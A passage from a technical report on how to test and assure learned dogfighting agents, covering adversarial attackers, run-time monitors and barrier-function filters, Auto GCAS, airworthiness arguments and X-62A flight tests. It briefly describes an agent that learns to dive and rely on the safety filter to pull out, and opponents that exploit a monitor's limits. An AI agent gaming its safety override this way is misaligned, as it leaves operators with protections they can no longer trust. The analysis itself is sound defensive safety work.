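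People outside the development team should build the withheld opponents, and the developers should not see them before the test. The set could include hand-written programs, agents trained with different rewards, and recorded human tactics. Testers should also remove individual rules from familiar opponents, as Han and colleagues did, because this takes little effort and can expose habits the agent has built around those rules. They should report the results for each opponent separately and show the worst result as prominently as the average. Once developers have used an opponent to improve the agent, that opponent is part of the training set, and the next version should be tested against new ones.

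Next, the testers train attackers with full access to the agent and a stated compute budget. The Go results suggest trying several budgets, such as 1%, 5% and 25% of the compute used to train the agent. Training PHANG-MAN's four networks took up to about 97 days in total on one machine with eight graphics processors. On the same machine, 5% would be about five days and 25% about 24 days. Either would be a small addition to a flight-test programme.

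Testing with a single attacker isn't enough to show that an agent is robust. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, some versions of KataGo looked robust because the attackers trained against them had got stuck, and a later attacker beat every version. Testers should therefore start several attackers from different points and give them different goals. Some should try to win, while others should be rewarded when the agent breaks a limit. The second group must obey the training rules, or they will learn to ram. A reviewer would learn more from a graph of the breach rate against the attackers' budget than from a single figure, since a rate that is still rising at the largest budget suggests that a better attacker would do more damage.

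Human pilots should then fight the agent in a simulator, trying to provoke unsafe flying as well as to win. They need more than the five fights Banger had against Heron's agent, and they should see recordings of the earlier tests, including the trained attackers' best fights. The Go expert's success suggests that people can turn a strange attack found by a machine into a practical one, and pilots may also think of tactics that no trained attacker found.

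Finally, the testers change the equipment. The opponent might turn faster, fly slower or have a longer-range gun, and the agent's own jet might be heavier, have less thrust or receive late position reports. Sun and Tan's F-22 results showed that small changes in the aircraft can matter as much as a new opponent.

An adversarial policy can also search for bad combinations of these changes. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) describes a training method in which a controller and an adversary take turns learning. The adversary tries to destabilise a small aircraft, and its disturbances stand in for errors in the simulator's model of that aircraft. Testers could train such an adversary against a finished agent, provided they limit it to changes that could really happen.

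A pass would support a fairly narrow claim, for example that no attacker tested with up to 25% of the agent's training compute made it break a limit in more than a certain share of fights, in this simulator and with these aircraft. That share depends on how many fights the testers ran and how many breaches they saw. There could still be an attacker within the same compute limit that causes breaches more often. A failure is more conclusive, because one repeatable way to provoke a breach disproves the claim that the agent avoids breaches.

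### Losing a fight and becoming unsafe

Most published tests count only wins and losses, which can hide information a safety case needs. Han and colleagues count both crashes and shootdowns as losses. Removing the opponent's climb rule raised the agent's loss rate from 9% to 31%, but the published figures don't show whether the agent flew into the ground more often or only got shot down more often. More crashes would be a serious problem for a safety pilot, while more shootdowns would hardly matter in mock combat.

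Pope and colleagues report losses from going below the 1,000-foot limit separately from other losses. Version 9b had no such altitude losses in its 300 test fights, while 11b had three. Version 11a had the same design as 11b but one day less of training. After that extra day, wins minus losses rose from 119 to 126, and altitude losses rose from none to three. Three events are too few to prove that the training made the agent less safe, but a team that looked only at wins minus losses would not have noticed them.

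An agent that loses to a clever attacker 80% of the time could still be suitable for a first series of test flights if it always keeps its distance and stays above the floor, but one that wins 95% of its fights would not be suitable if it came within 500 feet of its opponent in one fight out of 200. A team can accept a tactical weakness and tell pilots about it, but it has to remove a dangerous one or show that something else reliably prevents the harm.

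The testers should therefore run the attackers twice, once against the policy alone and once against the policy with the run-time monitor. In the earlier example, the policy and the monitor together allowed one breach in a million fights. An attacker that provoked a dangerous command in one fight in ten would raise that rate to one in 10,000, even if the monitor worked just as well. An attacker trained against both together might also find situations that the monitor handles badly, which could raise the rate much further.

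## Limiting what the agent can do in flight

An attacker who finds a weakness in an agent can make it issue a dangerous command. Run-time assurance can keep that command from reaching the jet's controls by placing a monitor between the agent and the controls. If the command would break a safety limit, the monitor changes it or hands control to a backup. The monitor is simple enough for engineers to verify.

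*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that such a monitor works the same way whether the commands come from a human pilot, an ordinary autopilot or a neural network. Engineers can therefore retrain the agent without verifying the monitor again. The paper also warns that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the agent, not replace it.

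### When the monitor has to act

A monitor that waits until the jet breaks a limit acts too late. A jet in a steep, fast dive 1,000 feet above the ground has not yet crashed, but no command can save it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no limit now, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the jet can stay within its limits. The safe set depends on how hard the jet can turn and on what the backup would do.

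Suppose a jet is in a 60-degree dive at 800 ft/s (about 475 knots), and the backup can pull *n* = 5 g. At the bottom of the pull-out, gravity cancels 1 g of the pull, so the radius is

R = V² / (g(n − 1)) = 800² / (32.2 × 4) ≈ 5,000 feet

and the height lost in levelling out is

R(1 − cos 60°) ≈ 2,500 feet

This slightly overstates the loss, because gravity opposes the pull less in the steep part of the dive. An exact calculation at constant speed gives about 2,340 feet.

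The jet also loses height before the pull takes effect, descending at 800 × sin 60°, or about 690 ft/s. If the monitor and the aircraft together take 1.5 seconds to detect the danger, roll the wings level and build up load, the jet loses about another 1,000 feet. The recovery must therefore begin about 3,500 feet above whatever the jet has to avoid. To protect the 5,000-foot floor for mock combat, it must begin at about 8,500 feet above the ground.

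### Switching to a backup

The simplest design lets the agent fly until the jet reaches the edge of the safe set, then switches to a backup manoeuvre such as the 5 g pull-up. Some versions return control to the agent as soon as the danger has passed. Others are "latched", meaning the backup keeps control until the jet meets set conditions, such as level flight above a certain height. Latching prevents control from switching rapidly between the agent and the backup.

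The X-62A's safety trips already provide this type of protection. They turn off experimental software if the jet leaves a flight envelope smaller than the F-16's full one, and the jet then handles like an ordinary F-16. Hobbs and colleagues used the trips as the second monitor in their Have Leash design.

The United States and Japan are also researching run-time assurance for uncrewed aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *US, Japan formalize SAMURAI project arrangement to advance AI safety* (2025) announced a 22 September 2025 agreement on a joint project, SAMURAI (Strategic Advancement of Mutual Runtime Assurance Artificial Intelligence). The two countries want its results to inform how AI-equipped drones fly with their next fighters. FlightGlobal describes a monitor that runs alongside the main AI and can switch the aircraft to a trusted fallback mode. The announcement gave no technical design,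 so it is not yet evidence that such a fallback would work in close combat.

Switching is fairly easy to verify because engineers can concentrate on the monitor, the switch and one backup manoeuvre. But it interrupts the agent abruptly. A sudden 5 g pull-up in a dogfight could lose the aircraft a good position, and an opponent who knew when it would happen could wait for it.

### Changing the command as little as possible

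A continuous filter intervenes more gently. At each step it sends the command *u* that is closest to the agent's command and still safe:

minimise ‖u − u_agent‖², subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

Here *h*, called a control barrier function, is a safety margin that is zero or positive in safe states, and dh/dt is how fast the margin would change under command *u*. The function α(h) is zero when *h* is zero and grows with *h*, so the margin may shrink quickly far from the limit, only slowly near it, and not at all at the limit.

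For the dive, let *H* be the jet's height above the floor and γ its dive angle. With a fixed allowance of 1,000 feet for the delay, the margin is

h = H − 1,000 − R(1 − cos γ)

If the jet pulls a load factor *N* with its wings level, γ shrinks at a rate of g(N − cos γ)/V. Choosing α(h) = h/2, with time in seconds, and putting these into the barrier condition gives the smallest load factor that the filter will accept:

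N ≥ cos γ + (n − 1)(1 − h / (2V sin γ))

The table shows the result in the 60-degree dive for two commands from the agent:

| Margin *h* | Smallest load factor allowed | Sent if the agent asks for 1 g | Sent if the agent asks for 4 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 feet | 0.2 g | 1 g | 4 g |
| 1,000 feet | 1.6 g | 1.6 g | 4 g |
| 500 feet | 3.1 g | 3.1 g | 4 g |
| 0 feet | 4.5 g | 4.5 g | 4.5 g |

The filter barely changes the agent's commands if the agent is already pulling out hard, but changes them more and more if the agent continues its dive. A switching monitor would have sent the 1 g command unchanged until the margin reached zero, and then commanded 5 g.

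A smaller α makes the filter act earlier and more gently, but keeps the agent out of airspace it could have used safely. The filter also needs a formula for *h* that is correct for every attitude and speed, and has to solve the minimisation many times a second. The minimisation is easy in the dive, where all load factors above a minimum are acceptable. When another aircraft is straight ahead, hard turns to the left and right might both be safe while everything in between leads to a collision. The set of safe commands is then non-convex, which makes the nearest safe command harder to find. *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (2025) addresses problems of this kind.

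### A filter on the X-62A

In September 2024, a team flew a filter called Guardrails on the X-62A. The team believes this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 test points over five flights. A human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and load factor, separately and together.

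Guardrails avoids the need for an exact formula for *h*. It repeatedly simulates what would happen if the backup took over now, and uses the smallest margin along that path as *h*. It then mixes the two commands:

command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−βh)

When *h* is large, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies the jet. At the edge of the safe set, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. The constant β sets how close to the edge control shifts to the backup. This method needs no minimisation, but it may not send the safe command closest to the pilot's.

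In the altitude test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling at 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor at 18,700 feet. The jet stayed between them. In another test, the pilot flew towards a virtual boundary, and Guardrails turned the jet parallel to it and held it there while the pilot tried to roll towards it. In a combined test, the pilot flew towards the boundary and the floor at the same time and then pulled hard to climb away. Guardrails allowed the climb but limited the commanded load factor to 4 g.

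Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, but the measured load factor exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. Guardrails kept its commands within the limits, but the real jet's response was more complicated than the simple lag in the model. A larger margin or a better model could fix this. This matters to a safety case because proving that the commands stay within limits does not prove that the aircraft will.

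The flights showed other weaknesses. When the pilot pushed against the floor, the jet bounced gently up and down because control kept shifting between pilot and backup. Guardrails also began to intervene relatively far from the floor. In some tests the jet lost speed rapidly because nothing limited its angle of attack or pitch.

The backup was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, designed for an upright jet with less than 90 degrees of bank. Fighters in a dogfight are often upside down or pointing steeply up or down, so a dogfighting agent would need a backup that works from those attitudes as well. The flights are good evidence that a filter can hold a real fighter within fixed limits against a determined pilot. They did not involve a learned agent or a second aircraft, and Singletary and colleagues leave collision avoidance with nearby aircraft to future work.

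### The record of automatic ground-collision avoidance

Switching has a much longer record in the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting in 2014. The system compares the jet's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

Auto GCAS is meant to stop pilots from flying working aircraft into the ground. DVIDS's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), a US military publication, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to these accidents. According to DefenceTalk, the Air Force had 34 such accidents in F-16s between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people.

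An incident in May 2016 shows why Auto GCAS has to act by itself. A student pilot passed out over Arizona in a turn of nearly 9 g, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor saw the danger early but was in another aircraft and could only give orders. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the instructor ordered the student three times to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the third call and levelled the jet out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

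The published counts of saves are fairly consistent:

- AFRL, the Air Force Research Laboratory, at one point counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest save in July 2020.
- The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) gives the Air Force Safety Center's figures as 12 F-16s and three F-22s. Disorientation was the most common cause.
- Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots.

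NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported in December that Israel's F-16s would get Auto GCAS. In announcing this, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division still said the system had saved at least 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Either the Air Force has credited it with no F-16 saves since early 2022 or the company has not updated its count. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy will also fit the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

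Twelve F-16 saves in about seven and a half years is 1.6 a year, compared with 2.6 F-16 crashes of this type a year between 1992 and 2004. The number of saves is therefore plausible, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of crashes that a working system failed to prevent. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died after becoming disoriented in November and December 2014, but the Air Force had only just begun installing the system, so those deaths are not clear evidence that it failed.

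False alarms also matter, because a system that pulled up too early would interfere with legitimate low flying, and pilots might stop trusting it. Air Combat Command lists preventing collisions as one requirement and adds that the system "should only activate when required to prevent ground collisions". But the aircraft loses height while the system waits, about 70 feet every tenth of a second in the dive example. Popular Science reports two saves of unconscious pilots in Nevada in which the system engaged at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground, compared with 3,500 feet in the example.

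Testers had to show that the system met both requirements. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the F-16 tests involved 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries, the last of them over Death Valley and the Sierra Nevada. Designers are still working on how to balance the two requirements. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) proposes a method based on barrier functions.

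This record is strong evidence that an automatic override can save a fighter that is about to hit the ground. It is weaker evidence of how often an override would work for a learned agent. Pilots want to avoid the ground and rarely need saving, but an agent with a bad habit might depend on the override in every fight.

### Avoiding an opponent who does not cooperate

Unlike the ground, an opponent moves, so a map can't show where it will be. Colonel Valpiani of the Test Pilot School told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the F-16 and F/A-18 communities had suffered dozens of mid-air collisions over the last few decades (*First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*).

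The Air Force has developed an Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System (Auto ACAS) and a combined version, Auto ICAS, that protects against collisions with both the ground and other aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues report that in Have Raider, an earlier formation-flying project, Auto ACAS only recorded when it would have acted, and the safety pilot was responsible for avoiding a collision. This is a low-risk way to find false alarms, but it does not show whether the manoeuvres would have worked.

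The main difficulty is that a safe distance depends on what the opponent does next. Suppose two jets meet exactly head-on, closing at 1,760 ft/s, and the monitor can command a 7 g turn instantly. That gives a sideways acceleration of about 223 ft/s². If *a* is the difference between the two jets' sideways accelerations, opening a gap of 500 feet takes about √(2 × 500 / a) seconds:

| What the opponent does | Time needed | Distance at which the turn must begin |
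|---|---|---|
| Turns the other way at 7 g | 1.5 seconds | 2,600 feet |
| Flies straight on | 2.1 seconds | 3,700 feet |
| Follows the agent's turn at 4 g | 3.2 seconds | 5,600 feet |
| Follows the agent's turn at 7 g | The gap never opens | No distance is enough |

The figures are rough because they ignore how turning changes the closing speed. The last row matters most, because a jet cannot out-turn an equally agile opponent who matches its every move, so no monitor can guarantee separation without assuming something about the opponent.

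*A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (Baheri, Ren and colleagues, 2022) proposes a monitor for small drones that uses precomputed tables of everywhere an aircraft could go in the next 5 to 20 seconds. The monitor covers fixed obstacles and other aircraft under known control, but the paper leaves an intruder that is "neither controllable nor predictable" to later research. The same approach would be very restrictive in a dogfight, because in three seconds a jet flying at 700 ft/s and capable of 7 g could be more than 900 feet to either side of its present course.

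*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combines collision avoidance and a range boundary in one filter. Singletary and colleagues, some of whom worked on the paper, note that this research was limited to theory and simulation.

In mock combat, it is reasonable to assume that the opponent keeps to the training rules. The rule that ends front-quarter gun attacks at 9,000 feet leaves enough room for the cases in the first three rows of the table. With this assumption, the safety case also needs evidence about the human opponent, such as how often pilots turn the wrong way at the merge. The two aircraft could also share their planned escape directions over a data link. Neither solution would work in war, where the opponent has no reason to cooperate.

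### The argument for airworthiness

*Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a neural controller with a filter could satisfy MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's airworthiness handbook. The handbook's usual logic is that an aircraft is safe if engineers verify it and its controller. With a filter, they can instead verify the filter and simpler properties of the controller and aircraft.

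The study covers two sections of the handbook and finds two criteria that a complex neural network could not practically meet by the usual methods. Criterion 14.3.3 requires an evaluation of whether the software contributes to hazards, and criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan for verifying how all the functions work together. Rowanhill and colleagues replace direct verification of the network with an argument in four steps:

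1. Every command from the network passes through the filter.
2. The filter sends on only commands that satisfy the barrier conditions.
3. If the aircraft satisfies those conditions now, some available command will let it satisfy them at the next step too.
4. The barrier conditions correctly represent the safety limits.

The third step extends the argument to a whole flight, because each safe moment leads to another. An opponent can invalidate this step, since a condition that depends on the other aircraft's position holds at the next moment only if that aircraft behaves as assumed.

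The argument also assumes that the aircraft carries out commands correctly, which the overshoots in Guardrails show is only approximately true. The models of the aircraft and of disturbances such as wind must be good enough, and the engineers must know the delays. The network and filter must also stay in control without interruption. If the safety pilot takes over and later switches them back on, the first step of the argument has to start again from a state that someone has checked.

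Rowanhill and colleagues say the argument needs 51 pieces of evidence, though the categories they list add up to 55. The largest category, mathematical proofs and analysis, has 11 items, and no category is devoted to flight tests. They conclude that the argument can satisfy criterion 15.2.3 but only part of 14.3.3, because it covers only the hazards that the filter's limits prevent. They did not have time to analyse other important sections, including those on systems and control behaviour.

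The study therefore offers a credible way to meet two difficult criteria, but does not show that any aircraft is airworthy. It also assumes a filter with explicit formulas for its barrier functions. Guardrails instead calculates its margin by simulating a backup manoeuvre, so a team using it would have to adapt the argument. Rowanhill and colleagues say the arguments would be very different for a switching design.

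### How the protection can fail

Limits can conflict. The dive example assumes a 5 g pull-out. If another rule limits the jet to 4 g, the height loss rises from about 2,500 to 3,300 feet, and a recovery started at the height calculated for 5 g goes about 800 feet below the floor. With an opponent above and the floor below, there may be no command that avoids both. Rowanhill and colleagues therefore require proof that the filter can satisfy all its conditions together. A team should also decide in advance which limit gives way if the filter cannot satisfy them all in flight, since dropping briefly below a 5,000-foot training floor is much better than hitting another aircraft.

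The filter also does not account for errors in its measurements. If the jet is flying 5% faster than its sensors indicate, the pull-out in the example needs about 250 feet more. If a position report is a quarter of a second old, an approaching opponent is 440 feet from its reported position, which is most of the 500-foot separation. Designers can enlarge the margins to cover known errors, and Hobbs and colleagues describe models that include uncertainty for this purpose. However, larger margins make the filter intervene more often, and they do not help with unexpected errors.

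An opponent could exploit the limits themselves. A pilot who knows that the agent's jet must start pulling out of a 60-degree dive at 8,500 feet could lead it down to that height, wait for the automatic pull-up and attack while the agent cannot choose where to go. At the merge, an opponent could fly straight at the agent and rely on the monitor to make it turn away first. Both tactics could beat the agent without breaking a limit, so they mainly affect how well it fights. They become a safety problem if the opponent drives the jet to a point where two limits meet, or keeps the agent and filter issuing conflicting commands until the jet runs out of speed. The bouncing and speed losses in the Guardrails flights suggest that testers should deliberately try to cause both problems.

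An agent trained without the filter may also behave badly once the filter is added. In training, its commands always had their normal effect. In flight, it might command a dive, get a pull-up and respond by commanding a steeper dive. The filter may still keep the jet within its limits, but the agent's earlier test results no longer describe how it will fly.

Training with the filter on solves part of this problem. The agent learns how the aircraft behaves when the filter intervenes, and the Have Leash study by Hobbs and colleagues notes that the filter also keeps exploration safe. But if interventions carry no penalty, the agent may learn to dive at full speed and rely on the filter to pull out, which would make it more dangerous than before if the filter failed. A sensible approach is to train with the filter and penalise the agent whenever it intervenes. A high intervention rate should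 count against the agent even if no test ends in a breach.

### Why a filter cannot show that a target is lawful

A filter can enforce a limit only if someone can write that limit as a condition on things the aircraft measures, such as height, speed and distance. But whether a target is lawful depends on facts such as who is aboard, what they are doing and which civilians an attack might harm. An attacking aircraft and one trying to surrender could have the same position, speed and radar signature. Any function *h* of those measurements gives both the same value, so it cannot permit an attack on one and forbid it on the other.

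Better sensors would separate some of these cases, but someone would still have to interpret the sensor data and apply the law to it. A filter could usefully block a weapon unless the jet was inside an approved area, the target's identification passed a set threshold and a person had sent an authorisation. It would guarantee only that those signals were present. A filter working as designed would still allow the weapon to be released if the identification was wrong or the person had made a mistake.

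## Flight testing on real aircraft

Simulated fights and proofs about a filter rely on a mathematical model of the jet, and flight tests show how accurate that model is. They also expose an agent to delayed data, imperfect sensors and a different computer, any of which can change how it behaves.

Developers train agents in simulators because real flights are expensive and supply little data, much of it classified. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* adds that more of what an agent learns carries over to a real aircraft when the simulation more closely matches the aircraft's flight, sensors and weapons. Engineers call the remaining difference between the simulation and the real aircraft the sim-to-real gap.

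### What changes between the simulator and the jet

No simulator reproduces a jet exactly. For the Guardrails flights, Singletary and colleagues used a model that treated the X-62A as a single point and left out wind and angle of attack. It did not predict the small load-factor overshoots seen in flight. A filter's designers can allow for such an error once they have measured it. A learned policy is harder to correct, because its developers may not know which of its behaviors depend on the error.

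Real sensors are also noisy. PHANG-MAN received exact positions, and Pope and colleagues experimented with giving their agents the change in such values since an earlier step. If an agent estimates speed from two sensor readings of position taken 0.02 seconds apart, a one-foot error in either reading produces a 50 ft/s error in speed. Engineers can average several readings to reduce the noise, but averaging makes the information older.

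The effect of old information depends on how the agent uses it. If the opponent is in a 7 g turn and the agent assumes it has flown straight since the last report, the agent's estimate of its position is off by about 1 foot after 0.1 seconds, 18 feet after 0.4 seconds and 110 feet after a full second. An error of 18 feet hardly matters for keeping the aircraft 500 feet apart, but at a range of 1,000 feet it is about one degree, enough to spoil a shot with the AlphaDogfight gun. An agent that treats the last reported position as current makes much larger errors.

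*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a learned interceptor that struggled to keep a moving target in view during flight. The team could not tell whether the policy or the perception system was at fault. One possible cause was that earlier flights had supplied data only 10 to 20 times a second, while the policy had trained with 40 to 50 updates a second. The team then replaced the real target with a virtual one, and the interceptor behaved much as it had in simulation over six engagements against a stationary target and eight against a moving one. This suggests that the policy had transferred successfully and that perception was the main problem.

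The flights with the virtual target also showed that training had not covered what to do after an interception, because simulated engagements ended when the interceptor reached its target. In three of the six engagements with the stationary target, the real aircraft flew through the target and then manoeuvred aggressively to find it again. A dogfighting agent could have the same fault. PHANG-MAN's simulated fights ended with the kill, but two real jets are still close together and moving fast when someone calls "knock it off".

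Developers can prepare a policy for such differences by varying the simulated aircraft's weight, aerodynamics, sensor noise and delays between training fights. This technique, called domain randomisation, discourages the policy from relying on one set of values. Pope and colleagues planned to add it before moving their work to small aircraft and eventually to full-size ones. Domain randomisation helps only with differences that the designers think to vary, and the interceptor's designers had not thought to continue its training past the target.

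### Why the type of computer matters

PHANG-MAN's outputs differed by about one part in a million between graphics processors, which was enough to reverse the result of a simulated fight. Pope and colleagues suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently, but did not confirm it.

Such small differences can grow because each command changes the situation in which the agent chooses the next one. If the difference between two simulated jets doubled every second, it would grow about a millionfold in 20 seconds.

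To fix this, the team truncated every observation to six decimal places and every command to two, and trained the policies that way. If one processor gives a stick command of 0.4372518 and the other gives 0.4372525, both become 0.43 and the two jets stay together. But outputs of 0.4399996 and 0.4400003 become 0.43 and 0.44.

Truncation therefore makes differences rarer but larger. If the outputs are spread evenly, two values that differ by one millionth will truncate to different numbers about once in 10,000 times. PHANG-MAN sent four control values 50 times a second, so this would happen roughly every 50 seconds. The two commands would then differ by 0.01, which is 10,000 times the original difference. Most short fights would match exactly, but some long ones would not.

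Truncation does not seem to have made PHANG-MAN fight worse. In 300 test fights, wins minus losses came to 111 for the last version without truncation and 98 for a version that truncated only the selector's values. The two versions that truncated everything scored 116 and 134. Chance and differences in training could explain all of these changes.

No flight can repeat another this exactly, because wind and sensor noise vary by far more than one part in a million. But if a difference that small can decide a fight, one simulated fight poorly predicts one real flight, so for a safety case testers need to run many fights with slightly different starting conditions. Engineers investigating a near-collision will also want to replay it on the ground, and the replay could mislead them if their computer gives different commands from the one in the jet.

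Testers can catch some of these problems before take-off. Search (2025), in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, describes the sequence teams followed in DARPA's ACE programme. They first ran the agent and a simulated jet entirely in software, then moved to hardware-in-the-loop simulation, in which real flight hardware works with a simulated jet, and only afterwards flew the agent. The hardware stage can reveal late commands and rounding differences while a failure is still harmless.

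### How the X-62A works

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Three systems connect an agent to its controls, and AFRL's *Modified NF-16 helps accelerate tactical autonomy development* credits two companies with building them:

- The System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS), from Lockheed Martin, hosts the agent's software. It tells the agent what the jet is doing and converts the agent's commands into a form that the jet can use.
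- The VISTA Simulation System (VSS), from Calspan, makes the jet respond like the aircraft that engineers want to imitate.
- The model following algorithm, also from Lockheed Martin, gives the VSS a more advanced way to model that aircraft.

The VSS works alongside the F-16's original flight control computer rather than replacing it, according to Calspan's *X-62A completes first successful VSS flight*. The ordinary F-16 controls therefore remain available when a safety trip or the safety pilot turns off the experimental software. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that the front seat usually holds an engineer who runs the simulation systems or someone who oversees the autonomous flying. That person must pass a flight physical but needs no special flying qualification, because the safety pilot is in the other seat.

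The safety trips let engineers update an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours, without airworthiness problems, according to an official from the Air Force Research Laboratory. The safety case for each flight therefore depended mainly on the trips and the safety pilot, so engineers did not have to prove every new agent safe from scratch.

The same protections limit what the flights can show about skill. Before its upgrade, the aircraft's simulation system worked only between −2.44 and +6.8 g, according to USAF Test Pilot School's *VISTA Software Enabled Control Overview*. An ordinary F-16 can pull 9 g. If similar limits applied in the later dogfights, an agent would have turned about a quarter more slowly than an F-16 pulling 9 g at the same speed.

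An aircraft that can imitate others may make the gap between simulation and real flight look smaller than it is. Engineers could adjust the X-62A to respond more like the simulated F-16 that an agent trained on, but they can't do this with a standard jet. An agent that flies the X-62A well would still need flight tests on the aircraft it is meant to fly.

### From simulated opponents to a crewed F-16

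DARPA had planned to fly the ACE agents on small-scale aircraft first, but went straight to the X-62A instead. This saved at least a year, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The agents did not have to adapt to a second kind of aircraft, but the programme gave up a stage of testing in which a crash would not have endangered a crew.

Agents first flew the X-62A in 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. The flights were shared by ACE, whose agents fought within visual range, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's Autonomous Air Combat Operations (AACO) programme, whose agents fought one-against-one beyond visual range. Engineers could switch between agents in minutes, and crews sometimes completed tests for both programmes within hours of each other. Agents flew the jet for more than 17 hours in total, according to 50SKYSHADES's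 *VISTA X-62 advancing autonomy and changing the face of air power*.

All the opponents and weapons in December were simulated. Flight testers call a computer-generated opponent "constructive". The agent receives data about this opponent while the real jet manoeuvres in empty sky, so the two cannot collide. Like the interceptor's virtual target, this tests whether the policy can control a real aircraft, but not whether it can track a real opponent.

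EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory supplied the ACE agents. These agents flew from different starting positions against several simulated opponents. Lieutenant Colonel Hefron, ACE's programme manager, said the team found no major problems but saw some differences from the simulations. DARPA's announcement did not describe those differences, which another developer would most need to know about.

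The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*. The total seems to include ACE's share of the December flights, so adding 12 and 21 would count some flights twice. Air & Space Forces Magazine instead reported that all 21 flights took place before the dogfights with a crewed aircraft.

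Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those 21 flights. They revised the software overnight and flew it the next morning, as FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports. They loaded some agents from laptops beside the aircraft and others after take-off.

Such quick changes are useful for research but complicate a safety case. A flight is evidence about the next day's software only if engineers can show that the overnight changes did not affect the behaviour in question. The 21 flights tested more than one version of the agent, and 21 flights would be a small sample even for a single version.

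In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. Lieutenant Colonel Maryann Karlen, deputy commandant of the Test Pilot School, said the team began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to offensive ones and finally to nose-to-nose engagements. This order makes sense as a way to increase the risk gradually. When the agent defends, the human pilot behind it largely controls how quickly the jets close, but the agent controls this when it attacks. In a nose-to-nose pass, safety depends on both the agent and the human pilot, and they have the least time to correct a mistake.

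Search, an Air Force test pilot of remotely piloted aircraft, explains that the opposing aircraft itself sent ACE agents the data they needed, so the agents did not have to find their opponent. The data consisted of fewer than 100 numbers, whereas a fighter's sensors can produce megabits of data every second. The flights therefore tested dogfighting against an aircraft that shared its data, even though its pilot was trying to win.

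This arrangement also relies on both aircraft knowing where they are. A jet that loses GPS has to estimate its position from its own motion, and Search gives a typical error of 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. At that rate, the jet's reported position could be wrong by nearly 500 feet after six minutes, which would use up the whole minimum separation even if the data link worked perfectly.

### Training rules, interventions and results

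The Defense Department said that the ACE team developed new ways to train and test agents for compliance with safety requirements and what it called ethical requirements. The safety requirements covered the limits of the aircraft and collisions with the ground or other aircraft. The ethical requirements covered the training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire, with nothing else in the way of a shot.

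The agents learned these rules largely in simulation, where they received rewards for correct behaviour. The developers added limits to protect the airframe between the early simulated victories and the first flights. Colonel Valpiani said agents flew only after simulations showed they were routinely safe. Officials did not publish the reward formulas or say how many breaches they would have accepted.

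DARPA reported that the agents broke no training rules during the test campaign. This result does not support FLYING's interpretation that the software flew as safely as a human pilot. Human pilots also complete most mock fights without breaking a rule, so a short campaign with no breaches could not distinguish a very safe agent from a somewhat less safe one.

The agents may not have come close to breaking the separation rule either. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports a closest approach of 2,000 feet, four times the usual minimum. The test plan may sensibly have required the extra distance, but in that case the flights provide little evidence of what the agents would do at 600 feet.

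Kohler reports that the safety pilots did not need to switch the agent off during the dogfights. Hefron told reporters that the pilots had not needed to take control during the earlier flights either. This is encouraging, because the pilots could have intervened at any time. However, the X-62A's automatic safety trips can also switch an agent off, and officials did not say whether the trips had done so.

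A count of those trips would help a reviewer more than the number of pilot interventions. No trips would mean the agents stayed within their limits without help, while trips in every flight would mean the aircraft was safe mainly because of its protections and the agents might be dangerous on a jet without them. A full record would also include the closest distance in every pass and the jets' closing speed at that moment.

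When DefenseScoop published its report in April 2024, the Defense Department had not disclosed who won, and Hefron declined to say because the results were classified. In December 2023, after a DARPA briefing on crewed and uncrewed fighters, then Secretary of the Air Force Frank Kendall had said that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". It is unclear whether he meant the flights or simulations.

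The score would help in judging safety as well as skill. The rules would have been easier to obey for an agent that hardly threatened its opponent, so a record without violations is stronger evidence of safety if the agent was also fighting hard. DARPA says the autonomous combat manoeuvres continued in 2024.

### Flight tests up to the end of 2026

Most of the tests announced since then have involved other tasks or longer ranges:

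| Date | Aircraft | Test | Range |
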